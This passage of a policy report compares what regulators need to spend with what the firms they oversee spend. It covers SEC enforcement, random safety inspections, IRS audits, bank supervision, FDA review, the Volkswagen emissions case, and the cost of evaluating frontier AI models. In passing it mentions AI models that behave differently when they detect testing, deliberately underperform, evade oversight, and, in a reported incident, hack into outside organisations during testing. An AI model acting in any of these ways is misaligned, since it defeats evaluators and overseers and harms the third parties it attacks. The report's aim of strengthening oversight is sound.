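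That conclusion needs some caution because the SEC's enforcement costs in the model include the political trouble of punishing a large company, which more money may not reduce. A 10% larger budget is therefore not equivalent to a 10% cut in those costs. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the duties of executives and auditors, so some of the improvement after 2002 may have had nothing to do with the SEC.

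Blackburne's findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, even though both studies looked at accruals. Blackburne studied routine review, which reaches many firms before anyone suspects them, while Chen and colleagues modeled penalties for misconduct. The changes they studied also differ in size. At the SEC office for information technology, capacity typically varied by 29% around its ten-year average, before Blackburne's adjustments. If both estimates are roughly right, the SEC would gain more from extra reviewers than from cheaper prosecutions. That fits the belief Becker reported that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity.

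A shortage of money may also matter less than it seems if the agency drops its least important cases first. *The road not taken*, which compares SEC sanctions with class actions that investors settled without any SEC case, tests this. It uses 354 firm-years of misreporting that the SEC had investigated and that had probably also led to a settlement in court. The SEC was more likely to take no action when its backlog was large. But it was less likely to drop a case if the misreporting was large or had lasted a long time, and this tendency was stronger when the backlog was larger.

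If an agency already pursues the most serious cases it identifies, more money would mainly pay for less serious ones, and each extra dollar would achieve less than the average dollar does now. However, the comparison can include only misreporting that someone discovered. An agency that chooses well among the cases it has identified may still miss the largest fraud, as the SEC did with Madoff.

### Inspections chosen at random

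All the studies of the SEC rely on estimates of what would have happened with a different level of oversight. Such estimates are much more reliable when the targets of inspection are chosen at random. Workplace inspectors usually visit because of a complaint or an accident, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous than the rest. A workplace may also improve after a bad year without any inspection. For such reasons, ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, as AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) points out.

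California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces selected for these inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The team found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival.

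This is stronger evidence that an overseer can change what firms do than any of the SEC studies provide. The outcome measured is also worker injuries rather than the agency's own count of cases. An inspector can notice a missing machine guard no matter how much the owner spends on lawyers.

The experiment measured the effect of an inspection, so to work out the return on an extra dollar, California would also need to know what each inspection cost and whether the next few hundred workplaces would respond in the same way. The 9% may also understate the whole programme's effect. Employers who weren't selected knew that an inspector might come next time, and if this made them more careful, the comparison leaves out part of the benefit.

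### Tax audits of the rich

The calculation is easier for tax audits because their costs and results are both measured in dollars. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used internal accounts and audit records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. They estimated that another dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

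Most of the revenue from a tax audit arrives after the audit is over. On average, a dollar of IRS audit spending from tax years 2010 to 2014 raised $2.17 at first, according to a summary by Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), two of the economists who did the research. For people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, it raised about $3.20. The economists used audits that the IRS had assigned at random to see what people paid in later years. Those payments added at least three times the initial amount, so an audit that raises $3.20 per dollar at first would raise at least $12.80 per dollar in total.

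The IRS carried out 40% fewer audits for tax year 2014 than for 2010, which allowed Boning and colleagues to study the marginal return directly. The lost audits would have raised more per dollar spent than the average audit, so they were not the agency's least productive ones. Revenue per audit was about the same, but an additional audit cost less than the average one because of economies of scale. An agency that already has trained staff and computer systems does not have to pay for them again each time it starts another audit.

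Enforcement therefore does not always have diminishing returns. The SEC appears to drop weaker cases when it is busy, while the IRS lost audits that were worth more than they cost.

These results bear on whether an agency can afford to oversee wealthy people and firms. Audits of high-income taxpayers cost more, as one would expect if their finances are complicated and their advisers are good, but the extra revenue more than covers the extra cost. The IRS can therefore have good reason to spend more on auditing a richer person without having to match what that person spends.

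A technology company, however, may be able to dispute a tax bill for much longer than a wealthy individual can. The revenue is also a transfer from taxpayers to the government, not a net gain to society. The team separately estimated the burden on taxpayers and concluded that audits raise money with less loss of public welfare than other methods do. A safety regulator cannot make the same calculation without putting a price on the accidents it prevents.

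### Whether supervision has to grow with the bank

If regulators had to match a firm's total resources, their budget for overseeing it would have to double when the firm doubled in size. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) compared the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors recorded for each bank with the bank's size and rating. Larger banks took more hours, but a bank twice as large took less than twice as many.

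According to slides from the New York Fed, among banking groups with at least $1 billion in assets, a bank with 1% more assets takes about 0.62% more of supervisors' hours. A bank twice as large therefore takes about 54% more hours, and one a hundred times as large takes about 17 times as many. Supervisors also spend more time on riskier banks. They rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a bank rated 3 takes nearly twice as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1, about the same increase as from having almost three times the assets.

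Supervisory hours grew more slowly than bank assets, which could mean that large banks are easier to supervise or that the Federal Reserve neglects them. A later version of the study, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend 2022), used a model to separate what an hour of supervision achieves from how much supervisors care about each bank. It found that supervisors give large banks more weight, which suggests that the economies of scale are real. The model also indicated that supervision reduces banks' risk.

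These savings do not remove the need for money. Eisenbach (2016) reported that when banks get into trouble, supervisors find the extra hours by spending less time on small banks, while leaving the time for large ones unchanged. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that supervisory time was particularly scarce around the financial crisis. After 2008, the Federal Reserve moved more hours to large banks, which increased the average risk across all banks. The change may still have been sensible, since the failure of one very large bank can do more damage than the failure of many small ones.

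The same relation would give a bank that had grown fivefold about 2.7 times as many hours. Anthropic's operating costs grew fivefold in a year, but the comparison with banks may understate how much more work an overseer of AI would have. A bank can double in size by making more loans of a familiar kind, whereas an AI developer that spends five times as much may produce a model with new abilities, each of which can require new tests. The relation also leaves out the cost of each hour, and a supervisor may have to pay much more for people who understand the most complicated firms.

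### Somewhat more money and equal money

Researchers have mostly studied agencies with small budgets that rose or fell somewhat. The SEC office that reviewed manufacturing and construction companies had about $9.8 million a year for 842 firms. That is roughly $11,700 per firm, or ten working days of one employee's time. Doubling that budget would be a big increase for the SEC, but a large manufacturer would still spend far more preparing its accounts. Blackburne's results therefore come entirely from budgets well below parity with the firms.

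These estimates also don't compare the agency's spending with what the firm or taxpayer spent on the same matter. Jackson and Roe divided budgets by national income, and Blackburne divided them by the volume of filings. Without data on the firm's spending, the estimates can't show whether an agency with half of a firm's resources does better than one with a tenth.

A high marginal return is a good reason to spend more, but it doesn't determine where to stop. If another dollar of audits brings in $12, the IRS should expand until the return falls to what the government could get elsewhere. That might happen at twice its present budget or ten times, and there is no reason to expect it exactly when the IRS spends as much as the taxpayers it audits.

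A low return doesn't prove that an agency has enough money either. If a task has a minimum cost, a study of a budget increase that left the agency just below that minimum would find a marginal return of zero.

In Tullock's model of contests, returns to spending diminish from the first dollar, but in Hirshleifer's they rise until parity. If Hirshleifer's model is right, a study of poorly funded agencies would underestimate what parity could achieve. Jackson and Roe's weak signs of diminishing returns fit Tullock's model slightly better, but the size of a stock market is a very indirect measure of how often a regulator wins. A proper test would need many similar disputes in which some agencies spent about as much as the firm and others spent much less.

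## Making firms supply the information: compelled access and disclosure duties

Most studies of enforcement budgets compare agencies that have different amounts of money but similar legal powers. A legislature can also help an agency by giving it the power to make firms supply evidence. How much this saves depends on three costs.

An agency that gathers its own evidence pays to produce it and to read it. When the firm has to supply the evidence, the agency pays to read it and to check it against something the firm does not control, so it saves money whenever checking costs less than producing. The danger is that the agency will skip the check and believe what it reads.

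### How drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must show that the drug is safe and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. If the evidence is missing or unconvincing, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA does not have to prove that it is dangerous or ineffective.

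The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people. The company may start these trials after 30 days unless the agency stops it. Small trials come first, to find side effects and a suitable dose. Larger ones usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company pays for all the trials and submits the results, normally with data on individual patients, so that FDA statisticians can redo its calculations. The agency's doctors and chemists review the rest of the application, and its inspectors can visit trial sites and factories.

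A team including Johns Hopkins University researchers estimated that the main trials behind the new drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million each. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data. That fee is only a rough guide to what a review costs, since companies also pay annual fees and Congress adds money. Still, the FDA can judge a drug without repeating the trials. It needs several thousand specialists to do so, and no disclosure duty could replace them.

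Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug without the FDA's approval if the agency had not objected within 60 days. In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application with a chemist and a pharmacologist. She repeatedly told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

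In 1962, Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval before any new drug could go on sale. Slow reviews have since cost companies sales, which gave the industry a reason to accept fees in 1992 that paid for more reviewers. The rule also makes patients wait longer for good drugs when the agency is short of staff.

### Volkswagen and the $50,000 road test

Carmakers also supply much of the evidence about their own products. In the United States, they run most emissions tests themselves and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. Both run the car on rollers in a laboratory, using the same fixed pattern of speeds.

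From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and weakened them on the road. However many times the EPA repeated the test, it would get the same misleading result.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, uncovered the difference almost by accident. It hoped to show European regulators that diesels built for America's stricter limits were clean on the road, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars. Most press accounts put the contract at about $50,000. In 2013, the engineers connected a portable analyser to the exhaust pipes of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They drove the cars on set routes in California covering highways,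 city streets and hills, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. They then compared each car's nitrogen oxide emissions per kilometre with the legal limit.

The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory, so a broken part was an unlikely explanation.

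The road test did not prove fraud. When regulators asked about the results, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the cars again in 2015 and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September, after regulators threatened to withhold permission to sell its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-cheating software.

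Volkswagen had annual sales of about €200 billion, yet engineers on a tiny contract found the decisive clue because they chose their own test conditions. An agency that spent a hundred times as much repeating the official test would have learned less. But the cheating had gone on for years before anyone drove the cars with an emissions analyser on board, and regulators then needed a laboratory and the power to stop sales to make the company confess.

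Evaluating an AI model is harder than testing a car's emissions. Anyone can rent a car to test, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Emissions testers could also compare their results with a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides, and no such limit exists for most dangerous AI abilities. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as the Volkswagens did.

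### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access to models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documentation and any other information needed to show compliance. According to the legal news site Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then order the developer to correct a problem or, in serious cases, restrict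 the model's availability in the Union.

A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2.4 billion at its rate of sales in late October 2026. A fine that large would outweigh the gain from hiding almost any document, provided the Commission was likely to notice and willing to impose it.

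The European Union's willingness to use its enforcement powers is uncertain because the largest developers are American. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump threatened the Union with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under its digital competition rules.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers.

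Some of the requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. An official can check in minutes whether a company has published a summary, but judging the quality of a safety assessment requires a specialist.

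The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq, however, describes the requests to model developers as legally binding. It is also unclear when the Commission can interview staff. AP reported that the Commission reserves the right to question company staff during investigations, but Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for a narrower group of products, such as AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Interviews matter because an engineer's answers can reveal what a carefully drafted document leaves out.

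### Disclosure laws in California and New York

American states have relied on disclosure more than on access to models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

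New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At its October rate of sales, Anthropic took in that much about every six and a half minutes. A fine of that size would not deter a company from concealing a fault that could delay a major release, so most of the deterrence has to come from bad publicity, lawsuits and honest employees.

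Neither law gives the state a routine right to test a model. An official can check that a company has published its plan and look for contradictions between its reports, but otherwise must rely on the company's description of the model.

Incident reporting is the most valuable part of these laws for a poorly funded agency, because the developer often learns of a failure first. In July 2026, AP reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. A state office would have struggled to discover this itself, whatever its budget.

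Congress may override the state laws or add to them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would set its own requirements for frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers for three years. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that by December Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, expand safety incident reporting and make developers disclose work on AI systems that help build their successors.

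Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous events to the Commerce Department within seven days. *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a press release carried by the Gladewater Mirror, lists among these events attempts by a model to evade human oversight and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

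### Voluntary access in the United States

No general federal law entitles the government to test models before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). The framework covers models whose cyber abilities exceed a classified threshold, which the director of the National Security Agency applies. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

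Voluntary access has produced real testing. CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had frequently given it versions with reduced safeguards or none. A regulator with a legal right to access models might not have received more.

But a developer can stop cooperating when it has the most to hide. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the government could miss risks if the threshold covers too few models or the review is too short. The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

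The public cannot easily judge how well the framework works. The White House completed it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

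Developers may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows the government might do this has good reason to cooperate, but outsiders cannot tell what it has agreed to or whether its competitors face the same demands.

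### When the government misses its deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before first release and again after substantial modifications. Developers would also have to supply information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

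The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend the deadline once by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Under this rule, the NSA's capacity would determine how many models received a full review before release. Suppose it had three review teams and each review took the full 60 days. The teams could complete about 18 reviews a year, so if developers submitted 30 new or modified models, 12 could be released without a finished review. If five models arrived in the same week, the teams could review only three of them in time, even if they had been idle for months.

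By this calculation, the number of staff the NSA needs depends on the developers' release schedules, not their wealth. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would gain from submitting several modified versions at once, so the NSA would need enough teams for the busiest weeks of the year. That is a demanding requirement, but it still falls far short of matching the developers' resources.

A shortage of reviewers hurts the company under the FDA's rule, which gives it a reason to support a larger budget, but would help a developer that wanted a quick release under Gottheimer's bill. The bill is closer to the drug law of 1938, under which Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only by restarting the review clock. A similar power to stop the clock would prevent a developer from using up the 60 days by sending incomplete information.

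A deadline prevents an understaffed or hostile agency from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing, which would deprive the public of whatever benefits the model offered. Congress could keep the deadline and still avoid unreviewed releases by giving the NSA enough funding to review the expected number of models. Gottheimer thinks private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to cover a shortfall at the NSA.

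### What an evaluator can establish at each level of access

A right to "access" can mean very different things. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to work.

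| Level | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and written reasoning from the model, including versions without safety training; the option to switch off filters; basic facts about training data and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses, and dangerous abilities that appear when the evaluator asks the right questions |
| 2 | Everything in level 1, plus further training of the model on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind its answers, the filters' responses and details of the company's test methods | More precise estimates of ability, abilities that ordinary questions miss, and how well safeguards hold up under attack |
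| 3 | Everything in level 2, plus the model's internal calculations, full access to its filters, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days | Signs of hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance inside the model, and whether the company's reported results are accurate |

At the first level, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that writes working malicious software for an evaluator clearly has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly. At the second level, evaluators can train the model further, which helps them tell whether it lacks an ability or just hasn't shown it.

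Better access can also save money. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with a tool that shows how likely the model is to give that exact answer could find the risk with a single calculation. The saving is smaller in practice because the model could express the same dangerous content in many ways.

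However, most deeper access requires more work from the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra information helps little if the evaluator has no time to use it, and that full documentation cannot replace the ability to look inside the model. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. An agency with level 3 access and a few generalists would probably learn less than a skilled team with level 2 access.

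Developers object that deeper access could expose their secrets. Evaluators can use the probabilities behind a model's answers to work out details of its design, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, restricting and logging what evaluators do, and using confidentiality agreements. They think developers can already provide level 2 access, but they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried level 3 methods on a closed commercial model.

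The proposal describes practices publicly known in January 2026, so companies may have granted more access in private. In September, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with desks, badges and company laptops. Evaluators could then learn things they could not get through written requests, for as long as the company allows the access.

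### Who reads the documents

Sceptics of disclosure object that documents are useless to an agency without people who can read and challenge them. The SEC's oversight of Bear Stearns supports this objection, since its monitors knew a good deal about the firm and did little with that knowledge.

Reading the disclosures is manageable, but challenging them is much harder. If 30 companies each sent the AI Office 500 pages, one person who read 200 pages a day would finish in 75 working days. But suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95% of a set of hacking tests. A reader who has never run such a test may accept the figure, while a specialist would ask whether the model had the right tools, how many attempts it got and whether its safety training had made it refuse.

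An agency can reduce its workload by asking fewer companies better questions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the AI Office has only about 35 people on enforcement and should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Complaints can also help the office decide whom to question and about what. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain to the office about the model's developer, and the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

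The Ranbaxy case shows how much a whistleblower can narrow a regulator's search. In 2005, Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian drugmaker, told the FDA that the company had invented data in its applications. The agency had received those applications without recognising the fraud. Investigators learned from Thakur which data and factories to examine. Even with his help, the case took until 2013, when Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million.

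Whistleblowers are less reliable than regular inspections because nobody can schedule them. SB 53 gives its special protection mainly to employees who work on managing serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may hesitate to report a problem. The agency also has to recognise a good tip, which the SEC failed to do several times with Madoff. Employees can report only what someone in the company knows. If a model has a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for, document requests and whistleblowers won't reveal it, and only a new test of the model can find it.

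## What it costs to evaluate a frontier model compared with training one

Testing a frontier model costs far less than training one, and people who argue that regulators don't need to match firms' resources rely on that difference. The size of the difference depends on what is being tested. Running a model on some sets of exam questions costs less than $100, while testing whether it can do a week of expert work may cost millions.

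### What developers spend on training

R&D compute is all the computing power a developer uses for research and development. It includes the final training run, which produces the model customers use, as well as experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final training runs for models it released.

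Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that opened their accounts before selling shares in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. The companies disclosed the totals, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations in each:

cost = calculations / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

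Chip speed is the peak number of calculations per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 calculations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million. It costs $56 million at 15% and $3, and $12 million at 35% and $1.50. All these values fall within the ranges Denain and Wu considered plausible, so their percentages are rough.

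The cost of a test is more fairly compared with the cost of the final training run than with total R&D spending, because an evaluator does not have to repeat the developer's failed experiments. But R&D spending pays for the next model, which the evaluator will also have to test.

The 2024 figures are out of date. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports, and the company exceeded that in the first half of 2026 by spending at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on all research and development in 2025, including salaries, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but this includes the cost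 of serving customers.

Neither company has published what its final training runs cost in 2026. If Anthropic's runs took the same share of its $5.93 billion as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's sample, they cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion in six months. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether those shares still apply.

Total compute spending is better documented. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, and Tom's Hardware reports that it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute. That works out to about $5.6 billion of compute spending in the second quarter. If this figure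 and You's are both right, spending rose by roughly 75% from the second quarter to the third.

### What a set of tests costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public project that compares AI agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis by the EvalEval Coalition. That is less than $2 for each of the project's 21,730 attempts, or about $490 to test one model on one benchmark. An independent researcher who repeated much of this work spent $46,000. Even the larger sum is less than 0.01% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024.

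Individual evaluation runs can cost far more or less than the average. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, one full run cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829. Developers charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, and their prices differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

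The software that lets a model use tools also affects the cost. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. An evaluator can therefore spend much more without getting better results.

These figures cover one run of each test, which is often too few. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on the same task eight times in a row. With a 60% chance on every task, it would have passed fewer than 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have passed some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. A single run cannot show this difference. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

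### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Researchers have greatly reduced the computing needed to run older question sets, because most of the questions add little information once a model has answered the others. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, has about 14,000 questions. Researchers cut it to 100, with an error of about 2%, by estimating how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A similar approach cut the computing for HELM, a larger collection of tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

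An agent test usually has far fewer tasks, and each can take hundreds of steps. Two attempts at the same task may diverge early and end differently, so each task needs several attempts. The best method Hugging Face describes for shortening these tests keeps only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

That method suits a leaderboard better than a safety regulator, which mainly needs to know whether a model can do something harmful at all rather than how it ranks. The method preserves the order of the models but drops the tasks that hardly any agent has solved, where a dangerous new ability would first appear.

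Some benchmarks take a lot of compute because the tested system has to train other models. The Well, which tests models that simulate physical and biological processes, is an extreme case. Training one such model takes 12 hours on a single chip, but the benchmark requires 80 training runs for each new design. Evaluating these small models therefore takes far more compute than training one, and frontier models differ only because their training takes so much.

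### How the token budget changes the result

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Evaluators usually cap it to save money by stopping an agent after a set number of tokens. Until recently the cap made little difference, because agents tended to get stuck early.

In March 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the agents couldn't do those tasks.

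Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Another 16 points would require three more doublings, to 400 million tokens, so each further gain of the same size costs the evaluator more than the last.

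Using more tokens in a test also greatly increases a model's estimated time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimated horizon at the frontier for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A government that relied on the cheaper test would underestimate the time horizon of such models by a factor of about seven.

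A low cap can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that rate also applied to the past year, the 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months.

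Giving a model more tokens does not improve its performance on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with five attempts per task, or ten where they compared two forms of feedback. For five of the benchmarks, they calculated how much models gained when the token budget rose from the usual maximum to a much larger one.

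| Benchmark | Usual maximum, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

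The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving well before 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. An agent that gives medical advice can't check its work this way.

Evaluators can raise a model's score by telling it whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues gave the model this feedback, but only 9 when they did not. A hacker often finds out immediately whether an attack worked, so a hacking test without feedback could make a model look safer than it is.

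### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Tasks that take a person a minute took agents thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long work takes billions.

The figure for week-long work is uncertain. AISI also reports that token use rises with the time a person would need for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At the top of that range, a 40-hour task would need 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, or tens to hundreds of millions instead of billions. But a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. A budget of 2 billion tokens for a week-long task is therefore cautious and may be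 too high.

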